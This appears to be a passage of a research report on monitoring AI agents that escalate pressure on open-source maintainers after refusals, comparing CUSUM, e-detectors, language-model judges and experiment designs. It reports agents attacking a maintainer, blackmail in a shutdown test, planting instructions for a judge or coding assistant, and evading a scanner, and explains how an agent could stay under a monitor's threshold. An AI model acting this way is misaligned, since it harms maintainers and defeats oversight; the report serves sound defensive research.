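At h = 18.4, the bound guarantees at most about one false alarm per 100 days on this platform. But the 37-event delay is longer than most histories, so the monitor would miss nearly every campaign of this mild kind. Even the eight events needed at h = 4 are more than the six e-mails that Jigar Kumar sent in the xz case, although his later accusations would have scored above 2 and raised the total faster.

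Replacing CUSUM with a more sophisticated formula wouldn't help much. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites lower bounds on any detector's delay, and CUSUM approaches them as false alarms become rarer. In this example, cutting false alarms by a factor of ten always adds between four and five events to the delay.

Improving the scores or watching fewer events is more promising. If campaign messages scored 3 on average instead of 2, with the same spread, a CUSUM tuned to that difference would need about nine events to detect a campaign at h = 18.4. A monitor could also start counting only after a refusal. If 2% of the platform's events follow a refusal, false alarms at h = 4 would fall from an estimated 3,000 a day to about 60, which a small team could read.

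### Sudden jumps and slow rises

The reference value, 1.5 in the formula, is halfway between the two means. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) reports that this choice gives the shortest delay in detecting the shift it targets. A lower reference value suits smaller shifts but makes the chart slower to react to large ones.

MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh scores 5 but brings the total only to 3.5, below the alarm threshold of 4, and the apology then lowers it to 2. A CUSUM with these settings could therefore miss the attack, so a platform needs a separate rule for any single score of 5. If an agent instead goes from 1 to 4 and stays there, the second message at level 4 sets off the alarm.

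Slow rises are harder to detect. Suppose each message scores 0.1 higher than the last, starting at 1.1, as it might if the monitor averaged several judges' scores. The total stays at zero for five messages and reaches 4 only at the fourteenth, when the score is 2.4. If the average score moves from 1 to 1.4 and stays there, the total doesn't tend to grow, because 1.4 is below the reference value. Only a run of unusually high scores can then set off the alarm, and this takes about 39 events at h = 4 and more than 2,000 at h = 18.4. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites earlier work that found a badly tuned CUSUM can take longer to detect a real change than to raise a false alarm.

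One remedy for short histories is to start the total above zero. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* cites calculations by Lucas and Crosier in which such a head start sped up detection and had little effect when nothing was wrong. In the first example, starting at 2 triggers the alarm at the fourth event instead of the fifth. But Lucas and Crosier's result concerns a single process that runs for a long time, such as a production line. A platform would give every history a new head start, and with thousands of short histories a day, the extra false alarms would add up.

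### Moving averages, leaky totals and Shiryaev–Roberts

A moving average uses only the most recent scores, such as the last three. It is easy to explain, but if it covers three scores, a threat no longer affects it after three mild messages.

A leaky accumulator gradually reduces the weight of older scores. It might keep 70% of its old value and add 30% of the new score, so that a message's influence falls to about 3% of its initial level after ten more messages. If the value decays daily instead of with each message, escalation by an agent that returns every Monday can be harder to detect, because the value drops between visits. With a half-life of one day, less than 1% of last Monday's value is left.

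The Shiryaev–Roberts method is closer to CUSUM. Where CUSUM takes the starting point with the most evidence, Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence from all of them:

R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × e^(x − 1.5)

It raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold. The table uses e⁴, or about 55, which corresponds to h = 4.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
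| Average of last three | – | – | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Leaky accumulator | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 0.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 31 | 145 | 1,783 |

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both raise the alarm at the fifth event. On the scores that alternate between 1 and 2, CUSUM never raises an alarm, but the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R grows slowly and crosses 55 at the 42nd event. Whether that alarm is a fault depends on the platform, since 42 polite messages about a refused request are a burden too.

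*Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) used simulated hospital patients to compare a leaky accumulator with one that also had inertia. With the leaky accumulator, concern often faded after a patient briefly improved, but adding inertia kept it high. Both triggered calls for help at similar times, so the main benefit of inertia was that staff could see how long concern had been rising. The researchers chose the weights by hand.

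In a dispute, the brief improvement might be an apology. Inertia is reasonable if the agent is about to attack again, but unfair if the agent has really stopped, as MJ Rathbun apparently did with Shambaugh.

### Models of contact timing

None of these methods uses the time between messages. A Hawkes model, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, treats events as self-exciting, meaning that each one temporarily makes more events likely. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks. The expected rate of contact at time t is

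rate(t) = μ + the sum, over earlier contacts, of α × e^(−β × time since that contact)

where μ is the background rate, α is the jump after each contact and β sets how fast the jump fades. Suppose μ is 0.1 contacts a day, α is 0.3 and β is 0.5. A single contact raises the rate to 0.4 a day, and three days later it has fallen to about 0.17. On average each contact directly triggers α/β = 0.6 more, and counting the contacts that those trigger in turn, one spontaneous contact leads to 2.5 in total. If α/β reached 1, the contacts would multiply without limit.

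Giving refusals their own jump would be more useful for detecting escalation. The monitor could then check whether an agent contacts Dana more often after a "no" than after a question or a silence. Only a larger jump after refusals would suggest pressure, because fair conversations also come in bursts. Dana might ask for a test, for example, and get one within minutes.

Dana's five messages are too few to estimate a Hawkes model's three or four parameters. An operator might manage it by pooling hundreds of one agent's histories, but a maintainer could not. A Hawkes model of timing alone also ignores what the messages contain, so it suits detecting cumulative pressure better than detecting escalation. It would still miss a reminder that arrives every Monday, because a fixed schedule has none of the bursts that mark a self-exciting process.

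### E-detectors

CUSUM's false-alarm bound depends on having the right model of ordinary scores. Pressure scores are whole numbers from 0 to 5, so they can't follow a normal distribution. Shin and colleagues' e-detectors need much weaker assumptions.

E-detectors build on the idea of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the agent's behaviour isn't ordinary. If the behaviour is ordinary, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. A test with this guarantee is called anytime-valid. An e-detector starts a new gambler at every event because the change could come at any time. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that an e-detector can also handle a change of unknown size by averaging over gamblers who bet on small and large changes.

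For scores from 0 to 5, a simple e-detector is

M(t) = max(1, M(t−1)) × (1 + 0.5 × (x − 1.5))

This method assumes only that an ordinary agent's next score averages at most 1.5, given everything that came before. The scores don't have to be normally distributed or independent. To match the false-alarm bound at h = 4, M has to reach 55. With the scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, M reaches only 10.8, and it would take three more messages at level 4 to raise the alarm. CUSUM was four events faster because it started with an exact model of a campaign.

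Shin and colleagues tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, with a threshold that allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned, but it needed dozens of games to do so, and few agents send one maintainer dozens of messages.

The false-alarm guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses when the change happens, but it doesn't ensure that the e-detector will catch the adversary. The results on detection delay require stronger assumptions.

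### Counting by rejection

A monitor can also test more directly whether the agent gets harsher each time someone says no. It takes the highest score between each rejection and the next, and checks whether those scores rise. Four different scores have 24 possible orders, and only one rises throughout, so four strictly rising scores have a 1 in 24 chance if the order is random. Three have a 1 in 6 chance, which is far too high for the rise to mean much. Even four rising scores would turn up in about 417 of 10,000 randomly ordered histories.

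The strict version fails if one response is out of place or two are equal. Kendall's trend test instead counts how many pairs of responses rise and how many fall. If six different responses are in order except for one neighbouring pair, the chance that a random ordering would be at least that orderly is 6 in 720, or less than 1%. The test uses only the ranking of the levels, so unequal steps between them don't affect it. Ties are common on a six-level scale and weaken the evidence. For example, the responses 1, 2, 2, 3 would come out in that order by chance one time in 12.

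There may be very little data. Dana refused twice, so there are only two responses to compare. The first scored 1 and the second reached a high of 4, but two numbers rise half the time by chance. The monitor could instead treat each message after the first refusal as a separate response. The scores would then be 1, 2, 3, 4, an order with a 1 in 24 probability by chance, but someone has to choose that rule before seeing the scores. In the AISI case, counting rejections would have left nothing to test unless Demir's public objections were counted too.

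A low probability under random order also doesn't prove that the persistence was unfair. A good contributor tends to send the best new evidence first and may later have only a plain reminder or an appeal left, so fair histories can rise from 1 to 2 or even 3. A rise to 4 is much harder to explain this way.

Averaging over many agents can also produce a rise in the scores when no agent has escalated. Suppose half of all agents respond to the first rejection with a score of 1 and then give up, while the other half always score 3 and never give up. The average score rises from 2 after the first rejection to 3 after the second because the low-scoring agents have dropped out. A trend test should therefore compare each agent only with itself.

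### Missing events, dependence and agents that adapt

If the monitor misses the forum post on day 8, Dana's history becomes 1, 2, 4 and the CUSUM total reaches only 3. Missing events are unlikely to be a random sample, because people may choose private e-mail to make threats. When there is evidence of a gap, such as a deleted comment, the monitor can recalculate the total with several plausible scores for the missing event. Dana's total ends at 2.5 if that score is 1 and at 4.5 if it is 3. Anyone reviewing the history should know that the alarm depends on the score assumed for a message nobody has read.

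Some events add less evidence than they seem to. If an agent posts one criticism on three sites and each copy scores 3, the total goes from 0 to 4.5, though the agent may have made only one decision. It is better to merge near-identical messages into one event and record the number of channels separately. A scoring error that recurs in every message also inflates the total.

People and agents also have different baselines. A blunt but fair contributor whose messages score 2 on average from the start will set off the alarm after about eight messages. Comparing senders with their own past behaviour would help, except for new accounts, which have no history to compare against.

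An agent that learns how the monitor works could stay below the threshold. It might send a message at level 3, then write "Understood, I won't raise this again", which scores 0, and then send another message at level 3. The CUSUM total goes 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0 and never reaches the threshold of 4. This could also happen by accident if an agent apologises easily and forgets its promises. The monitor can prevent this by restoring the points it subtracted for a withdrawal as soon as the agent goes back on it, so that the third message at level 3 sets off the alarm.

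Keeping the threshold private would make deliberate evasion harder, but an agent can also learn to evade a monitor by trial and error, as the OpenAI agent did when it split up its login token to get past a scanner. A separate count of contacts would limit how long an agent could keep sending mild messages. Opening a new account may reset both totals if the monitor doesn't link the accounts.

### Results from agent and conversation logs

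Researchers have tried these methods on logs of agents that fail at tasks and of users who gradually push a chatbot towards harmful answers. Both cases differ from pressure on a maintainer, but the results show how the methods perform on short, messy sequences.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used CUSUM as one part of a detector for the chatbot problem. The table shows the results with and without CUSUM.

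| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Average warning before the chatbot complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| With CUSUM | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |

CUSUM reduced false alarms but detected fewer attacks, and later, as expected from the delay arithmetic. The conversations averaged only about five turns, and a language model wrote the harmless ones.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) provides the best evidence on history length. Its detector predicts an agent's next step, scores how surprising the actual step is, and adds up these scores with CUSUM. When a failure left nine or more steps to observe, the detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a detector with no memory. With three steps or fewer, the gain was 9 points. Some of the gain may come from the prediction model rather than CUSUM.

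Dubey's detector caught 4.8% of failures on a benchmark built by other researchers, with a threshold meant to keep false alarms at 5%. In 61% of those failures, the run ended within three steps of the first error. The detector also raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs when Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another. A pressure monitor tuned on one agent might fail in the same way if the agent's model changes.

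Anytime-valid tests have had some success with agents. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) used such a test to turn step-by-step quality scores into alarms. On a set of difficult questions, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, the test caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. Applying the limit directly to the raw scores caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%. On mathematics problems, with a limit of 30%, the test took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing run, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

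A false-alarm rate of 31% is tolerable when a false alarm only means restarting a task, but not when a platform is looking for one campaign in 1,000 histories. A stricter limit on false alarms requires more data. Sadhuka and colleagues found a few hundred labelled runs sufficient for their experiments. By their formula, setting the threshold alone requires at least 765 histories already known to be fair for a limit of 1%, and more than 10,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

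Some evidence also suggests that sequential tests are sometimes unnecessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the same sequential test with a simple rule that raised an alarm when any one score crossed a calibrated threshold. The simple rule was competitive overall and raised alarms earlier, but the sequential test caught the most harmful cases in conversations where people deliberately tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Sadhuka and colleagues found a similar rule much weaker, so the ranking seems to depend on the data and the scores.

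One likely reason the simple rule succeeded is that the scores in those conversations already took history into account. At each turn, a language model read the whole conversation so far and estimated whether it was safe. A threshold on that estimate therefore depends on the earlier messages, even though the rule itself keeps no record of them.

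## Language models that read the whole history

Change detection reduces each message to a number before it looks for a rise. A language model can instead read the messages themselves, in order, and assess where the exchange is heading or whether the pressure has already risen. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from research that uses models to predict derailment, the turn towards hostility in human arguments.

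### Forecasting when people turn hostile

In *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), Zhang, Chang and colleagues paired discussions between Wikipedia editors that began civilly but ended in a personal attack with discussions from the same page that stayed civil. A classifier that saw only the first comment and reply from each correctly picked the one that would end in an attack 61.6% of the time, compared with 72% for human volunteers. Direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common in the openings that led to attacks, while thanks, greetings and hedged statements were more common in those that stayed civil.

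A moderator has to judge each conversation on its own, rather than as one of a pair, and decide after each comment whether to step in. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) introduced a neural network called CRAFT for this version of the task. One part of the network turns each comment into a list of numbers. A second part processes those lists in order and keeps a running memory of the conversation, and a third uses that memory to estimate the probability that the next comment will be an attack. CRAFT raises an alarm the first time the estimate crosses a threshold.

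On Wikipedia, more than half of the attacks that CRAFT predicted came at least three hours after its first warning, but it also raised alarms on 44% of the civil conversations. In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) tried training a model to warn earlier. This reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were good, but severely when they were noisy. Labels for escalation by agents would probably be noisy, since scorers could disagree considerably about Dana's last two messages.

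*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. The models had to predict whether a moderator would remove a comment for rudeness. The most accurate, Google's Gemma2 9B, reached 71.0%, compared with 62.8% for CRAFT on the same data. Reading the history improved accuracy surprisingly little, as versions of the best models that couldn't use earlier comments were at most 2.5% less accurate. The history made more difference to whether a model withdrew a mistaken warning once the conversation calmed down.

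People are better at avoiding false alarms. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read the Reddit conversations one comment at a time. In the second round, they raised alarms on 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for Gemma2 on the same sample, but they caught only 55.6% of the conversations that derailed. On average they raised alarms at a lower estimated risk than the model did, so they weren't simply waiting for worse behaviour. They seemed to hold back when they expected tempers to cool.

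Kim and colleagues built a system that does something similar. When Gemma2's estimate crosses the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and if at least eight look calm, the system waits for the real reply. On the full test set, this reduced the false alarm rate from 34.3% to 26.7%, but the system also caught fewer derailments (68.4%, down from 76.1%), so accuracy didn't change.

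Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, also generated possible continuations of a conversation and used their consensus as the forecast. They report better accuracy than earlier methods. But Kim and colleagues say this work assumed the model knew when the conversation was about to end. When they averaged over simulated replies without that knowledge, false alarms rose slightly.

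### Forecasts for GitHub threads

In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) studied GitHub discussions, which are much closer to Dana's case. They collected 159 threads that had turned toxic and 207 that hadn't. A language model first summarised how the participants were treating each other, including changes in tone and what triggered tension. It then read only the summary and estimated the probability that the thread would turn toxic.

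With Qwen 2.5 and an alarm threshold of 0.3, the method missed 22 of the 159 toxic threads and raised false alarms on 8 of the 207 non-toxic threads. On a separate collection of 308 threads, the published rates imply about 18 false alarms among the 243 non-toxic threads.

| Test | When the model predicts | Accuracy | False alarms on civil conversations | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 1,270 Wikipedia conversations | After the first reply, choosing between two | 61.6% | Not applicable | Not reported |
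| CRAFT, 4,188 Wikipedia conversations | After every comment | 66.5% | 44.1% | 3 comments |
| CRAFT, 6,842 Reddit conversations | After every comment | 63.4% | 50.7% | 4 comments |
| Gemma2 9B, 19,578 Reddit conversations | After every comment | 71.0% | 34.2% | 3.9 comments |
| Gemma2 9B with waiting, nearly the same Reddit data | After every comment | 70.9% | 26.7% | 3.8 comments |
| *Toxicity Ahead*, 366 GitHub threads | Once, just before the first toxic comment | 92% | 4% | Not measured |
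| *Toxicity Ahead*, 308 other GitHub threads | Once, just before the first toxic comment | 91% | 7% | Not measured |

The GitHub results look far better, but the task was easier. Imran and colleagues cut each toxic thread just before its first toxic comment, so the model always received all of the build-up and was never tested on when to raise an alarm. In live monitoring, nobody knows in advance where that point is. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) did not compare against methods that make one prediction from a whole dialogue or its summary, partly because those methods don't update as the conversation develops.

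The researchers also excluded 34 threads where toxicity appeared without any earlier sign of trouble. If they had kept those threads and the model had missed them all, it would have caught 71% of the toxic threads instead of 86%. They would probably have excluded MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, which came after a single refusal.

Even when a thread showed signs of derailment, there was often little time to act. The median gap between the first sign and the first toxic comment was three comments, and 46% of the gaps were under eight hours. But a quarter lasted more than a week, so a monitor that stopped checking quiet threads would miss some of these cases.

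*Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025), an earlier study by much the same team, reached an F1 score of 70%, compared with 90% for the later method. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of toxic threads caught. Some of the difference may come from the data, because the earlier set had more than three non-toxic threads for every toxic one, which creates more chances for false alarms.

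### Setting up a judge for an agent's history

A judge decides whether the pressure has already risen, unlike a forecaster, which estimates what will happen next. In Dana's case, the judge would receive the agent's five messages with their dates and channels, her refusals, and the project's rule about human contributors. It should also receive the estimated probability that each account belongs to the agent, so that it doesn't treat a doubtful link as a fact.

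An operator can also give a judge the agent's task, every tool call with its input, output and the agent's stated reasoning, and the final answer. Seah and colleagues did this, and had their judges match the agent's behaviour to one of several defined outcomes, such as refusing a harmful task or carrying out part of it. Each outcome counted as a pass or a fail. A judge of escalation could similarly choose between no pressure, steady pressure, rising pressure and too little evidence, and quote the messages that support its choice. The last option matters because Seah and colleagues' judges could not mark a case as impossible to assess.

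Their human annotators could also see the judges' verdicts before giving their own, which may have increased agreement between the two. An operator checking a judge should therefore hide its verdicts from the annotators until they have given their own.

Long histories have to be shortened. *Toxicity Ahead* had a rule to delete the oldest comments first if a thread was too long, although no thread in its main dataset was. That rule would be bad for detecting escalation, because the oldest messages often include the first refusal and the reason for it. A judge that sees only the end of Dana's history might conclude that the agent was raising the faster function with her for the first time.

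The prompt in *Toxicity Ahead* excluded technical arguments and quotations from the model's summaries, which makes sense for predicting insults. But a moderator needs the technical content to tell whether a revised patch answers an objection. For agents, it would be safer to keep the original request and every refusal word for word and summarise only the messages in between.

The history also contains text written by the agent being judged, and an agent could hide instructions to the judge in that text. In the AISI case, the agent planted hidden instructions for a maintainer's AI coding assistant. The judge's own instructions can label the messages as evidence, which may help but is unlikely to work every time.

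### What long transcripts do to a judge

Xu repeated the data-leak experiment with agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Monitors that could compare two runs had done well on short exchanges. On long transcripts, two of the seven monitors that had been nearly perfect on short ones did barely better than chance. Average performance fell smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed that pattern, and the results on short transcripts didn't show which ones would fail.

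An operator therefore has to test a judge on histories as long as the ones it will read. One way is to take a long, harmless history, insert a refusal followed by a threat at different points, and count how often the judge finds them. This would probably expose real failures like that of Azarafrooz's model, which missed attacks when it read every session together.

A judge must also pay attention to the order of the messages. The clearest evidence that a model can do this comes from CRAFT. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil shuffled the comments that came before the one that triggered CRAFT's flag. CRAFT then dropped its prediction in about a fifth of the Wikipedia cases and 12% of the Reddit cases. When they shuffled the comments during training as well, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on Reddit.

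So CRAFT used the order, but not heavily. This is weak evidence about current language models that judge agents, because they are built very differently. An equivalent test would give a judge Dana's history with the e-mail about the article first and the offer of a human review last. If the judge still reports rising pressure, it is reacting to the worst message and ignoring the sequence.

### Compared with explicit change detection

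A model that reads the whole history can detect that the agent promised to stop and then didn't, or that a security claim appeared only after the refusal. A running total such as CUSUM can use these facts only if somebody thought to include them in the score.

Change detection has the advantage on error rates, because CUSUM's bound on false alarms follows from arithmetic, provided that ordinary scores fit the method's assumptions. A judge's error rates are known only from measurements on a test set, and they can change a lot with the settings. In *Toxicity Ahead*, raising Qwen's alarm threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the share of toxic threads it caught from 86% to 48%. The best threshold for the other model, Llama 3.3, was 0.3 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. So a judge's "probability" of 0.4 doesn't mean that four in ten such histories will escalate.

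The two methods also give different kinds of explanation. Anyone can redo a CUSUM total and see which messages raised it, but if Dana asks why the forum post scored 3, the answer still comes from a judge. A full-history judge can produce a written explanation of its verdict that quotes messages. A program can confirm that the quotations are real, and a person can decide whether they support the verdict.

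A model can summarise a conversation accurately and still reach the wrong verdict. In three of the eight false alarms in *Toxicity Ahead*, the summary was accurate but the model misjudged how serious the tone was. Little work has measured whether monitors point to the right messages. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors detect misbehaviour, but not whether they can identify the steps responsible, and notes that fully verifiable labels are hard to obtain even for detection.

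Keeping a running total takes less computation than having a judge reread the whole history after each new message. For a history of 40 messages, the judge would read 820 messages in total, while a running total needs 40 scores. The actual saving is smaller because whoever scores a message also has to read the earlier refusals. Imran and colleagues suggest updating a summary with each new comment instead of rereading the thread. That would also reduce computation, but a mistake in the summary could affect every later judgement.

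### Using a running score to choose what to read

A platform can keep a low-compute running score for every history and send only the suspicious histories to a language model for a full reading. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) describes a partial precedent, a prototype for Wikipedia moderators. At regular intervals, the prototype collected new comments, ran CRAFT on each conversation and added the result to a history of CRAFT's forecasts.

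The earlier example of a platform with a million events a day shows why this could help. At a threshold of 4, CUSUM would raise an estimated 3,000 false alarms a day, while the platform had about 100 real campaigns. If CUSUM caught 80 of them, the model would have to read about 3,080 histories instead of 100,000. If the model performed as well as the method in *Toxicity Ahead* did on that paper's main dataset, it would keep about 69 campaigns and 116 false alarms. About 37% of the remaining alarms would then be correct, compared with less than 3% before the model read them.

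That is probably too optimistic. The ordinary histories that CUSUM wrongly flags tend to contain blunt or repetitive messages, which may lead the model to flag them too. If it flagged 20% of them, only about 10% of the remaining alarms would be correct, though people would still have far fewer histories to check.

The full reading can't recover the 20 campaigns that CUSUM missed. The platform should therefore also have the model read a random sample of histories with low scores, to estimate how many campaigns CUSUM misses. It would still need the separate rule for any single score of 5.

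### Do models trained on quarrels recognise polite agents?

In Zhang, Chang and colleagues' data, gratitude and hedging were signs that a conversation would stay civil. A model that had learned these patterns could make the same mistake as a politeness classifier, and classify the agent's grateful e-mail as a good sign and Dana's short refusals as a bad one. It also wouldn't identify who was responsible, because these forecasters give one label to the whole conversation.

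These forecasters predict personal attacks, but a polite agent can escalate without making one. A forecaster that correctly predicts "no attack" would therefore miss the whole campaign.

Earlier comments helped only a little in Tran and colleagues' tests, which is another bad sign. Kim and colleagues point out that standard training shows a model each conversation as it stood just before the final comment. This pushes the model towards detecting immediate tension, but a courteous agent can keep tension out of its latest message.

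CRAFT didn't transfer well even from one group of people to another. Its best F1 score on the GitHub threads was 0.58, and at that setting it flagged about 95% of the non-toxic ones. Flagging every thread would have scored about 0.61. A newer model might do better, but good results on Reddit may not carry over to agents.

When Imran and colleagues marked where GitHub threads began to derail, they found that very polite phrases such as "I'm terribly sorry, but" could be a sign of trouble. Their two-step method gave general-purpose language models written instructions instead of training them on quarrels. An operator could rewrite those instructions so that the model looks for ignored refusals and threats to someone's reputation. The model might then recognise the e-mail to Dana as pressure, but the good results on toxic threads wouldn't show how often it was right about this kind of pressure.

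## Testing whether agents escalate after rejection

An interaction history can show that an agent became harsher after a refusal, but not that the refusal caused the change. The agent might have become harsher anyway as the run went on, or its operator might have told it never to back down. To separate these explanations, researchers need an experiment in which they control who gets refused and how. The investigations of the AISI incident offer useful lessons for designing one, although they tested whether a model would start or continue a hacking attack rather than whether refusal makes it harsher.

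### A simulated project

Suppose researchers build a copy of Dana's library, with its code, tests, forum and a few years of old pull requests. They ask an agent to get the faster function accepted and give it tools for editing code, commenting, sending email, searching the web and publishing posts. A simulated Dana refuses up to six times.

The whole test should run on a closed network, with software writing the replies that would otherwise come from the outside world. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing only after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

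The agent must be able to carry out the harsh options in the test. If it would attack the fictional Dana but can't register a blog, its results look the same as those of an agent that would never attack. In one of the simulated hacking challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5 gave up on reaching an outside project because it couldn't get an e-mail or GitHub account. Researchers can check that the tools work by ordering the agent, in separate runs, to publish an article criticising Dana.

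The test should also include mild options that work. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to expose a fictional man's affair to avoid being shut down. Aengus Lynch, the experiment's lead author, explained that if a model planned to e-mail the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line saying that the executive was on a plane. Removing the alternatives shows what a model can do without them, but it is weak evidence of what the model would choose if it had them. Dana's agent should be able to revise the patch, ask a question, publish its own copy of the library, or report that the request failed. Its instructions should make clear that reporting failure is an acceptable way to end the task.

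Mistakes in the instructions can also distort the results. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where AISI's staff had accidentally ruled out the intended solution, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The test also needs a person or a model to play Dana. In CoMPASS, the study of emotional attachment to chatbots, Singh and colleagues had a language model play the user. It could end the conversation early, and most conversations finished before the limit of 12 turns. This freedom makes a conversation more natural, but different agents then face different amounts of pushing. For a test of rejection, it would be better to fix the wording of each refusal and let a model add only one sentence responding to the agent's latest message. A separate check should confirm the added sentence contains no new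 reason or encouragement.

The model that plays Dana shouldn't also score the agent. Singh and colleagues used the same version of Claude Sonnet 4 to play the user and to serve as one of the judges, and they acknowledge that it could have the same blind spot in both roles.

### What to vary

| What the researchers change | Settings |
|---|---|
| Reason for the refusal | None, an objection that a revision could meet, or a rule that no revision could meet |
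| Explicit request to stop | Never, or with the third refusal |
| Memory between sessions | On or off |
| Strength of the goal | "Propose this change" or "Get this change merged" |
| Operator's instructions about refusals | None, "accept them" or "never back down" |

A session should end after each refusal, and a scheduled job should start the agent again on the next simulated day. Otherwise the agent has little use for its memory, and one that promises to leave Dana alone never gets a chance to break the promise. The researchers should also record whether an agent whose memory is turned off rereads the old thread.

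The operator's instructions matter because MJ Rathbun's personality file included a line about not standing down. If agents attack Dana only when told never to back down, operators could prevent much of the problem by changing their instructions. Attacks by agents told to accept refusals would be much more worrying.

### Comparison groups

According to Transformer, AISI complained in July 2025 that many tests for scheming, meaning secret misbehaviour by a model, lacked hypotheses and control conditions. A rejection experiment without a control would have the same weakness, because it couldn't separate the effect of refusals from behavioural drift.

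In the control, Dana sends the same number of replies at the same points as in the rejection runs, but makes no decision, writing for example, "Thanks, this is still in the queue." The agent goes through the same number of steps, sessions and simulated days. If 12% of agents eventually attack Dana after rejections and 9% do so in the control, rejection accounts for only about three percentage points. A request stuck in a queue might also keep the agent from its goal, so a second control could have Dana accept each change and ask for another small one.

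A rejection both blocks the agent's goal and comes from a person. To separate these two factors, the researchers could add a group in which the project's test server keeps failing but Dana rejects nothing.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used an obstacle of this kind. It gave each agent a task that could be completed with either a safe tool or a harmful one, and warned the agent about the consequences of the harmful one. Whenever the agent used the safe tool correctly, the tool returned an error that attributed the failure to the system behind it. Meanwhile, messages pressured the agent with deadlines, shortages of money and the like. The benchmark contains 5,874 tasks and 76,362 messages, or 13 per task, which is consistent with one message to set the task and twelve to raise the pressure.

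These tests put pressure on the model, so the results aren't evidence that agents pressure people. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity to choose the harmful tools, with a score of 79.0%. Sehwag and colleagues could link such choices to pressure because they also ran the tasks without it and found a lower propensity. But an agent that has reached the twelfth message has probably also seen the safe tool fail many times, so a rise over the twelve messages could come from stronger pressure, more failures or both.

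Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separated these effects better. They had simulated users dispute answers given by seven models. In some conversations the pressure grew over successive turns, while in others the user applied it once at a single strength. Mere repetition was a separate kind of pressure, and users in a neutral control only asked the model to double-check. Stronger wording added little to how often the models gave in. This too is a result about models receiving pressure, but the same groups would work for Dana's refusals:

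| Group | What the agent meets | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated refusal | Up to six refusals in the same words | The number of refusals |
| Firmer refusals | Up to six refusals, each firmer than the last | Firmness and number together |
| One firm refusal | The firmest refusal once, then brief acknowledgements | Firmness without repetition |
| Blocked, not refused | Six server failures and neutral replies from Dana | The blocked goal |
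| Control | Neutral replies, with no failure or refusal | The effect of a long run |

PropensityBench also shows that a tool's name can greatly affect the result. When Sehwag and colleagues gave harmful tools harmless-sounding names, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools and warnings were otherwise the same. Dana's agent should therefore have a tool called something like "publish_post", because a name like "publish_attack" might discourage the behaviour that the researchers want to measure.

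### Refusals that are wrong

An agent that gives up after every refusal would get a perfect score on a test that counts only how often agents pressure people. But it would be no help when a reviewer misreads a patch and rejects a fix for a real bug.

Basta and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by applying identical pressure when the user was right and when the user was wrong. They then measured how well each model told the two apart:

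d′ = z(H) − z(F)

In the study, H is the share of correct challenges to which the model gives in, and F is the share of incorrect ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a standard normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means the model gives in to correct and incorrect challenges at the same rate.

For Dana's agent, H could be the share of mistaken refusals that it contests with evidence, and F the share of sound refusals that it contests. If these are 80% and 20%, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. Suppose the operator then tells the agent to be more careful about arguing, and the shares fall to 50% and 5%. The agent bothers Dana much less, but d′ is still about 1.6, so it is no better at recognising her mistakes.

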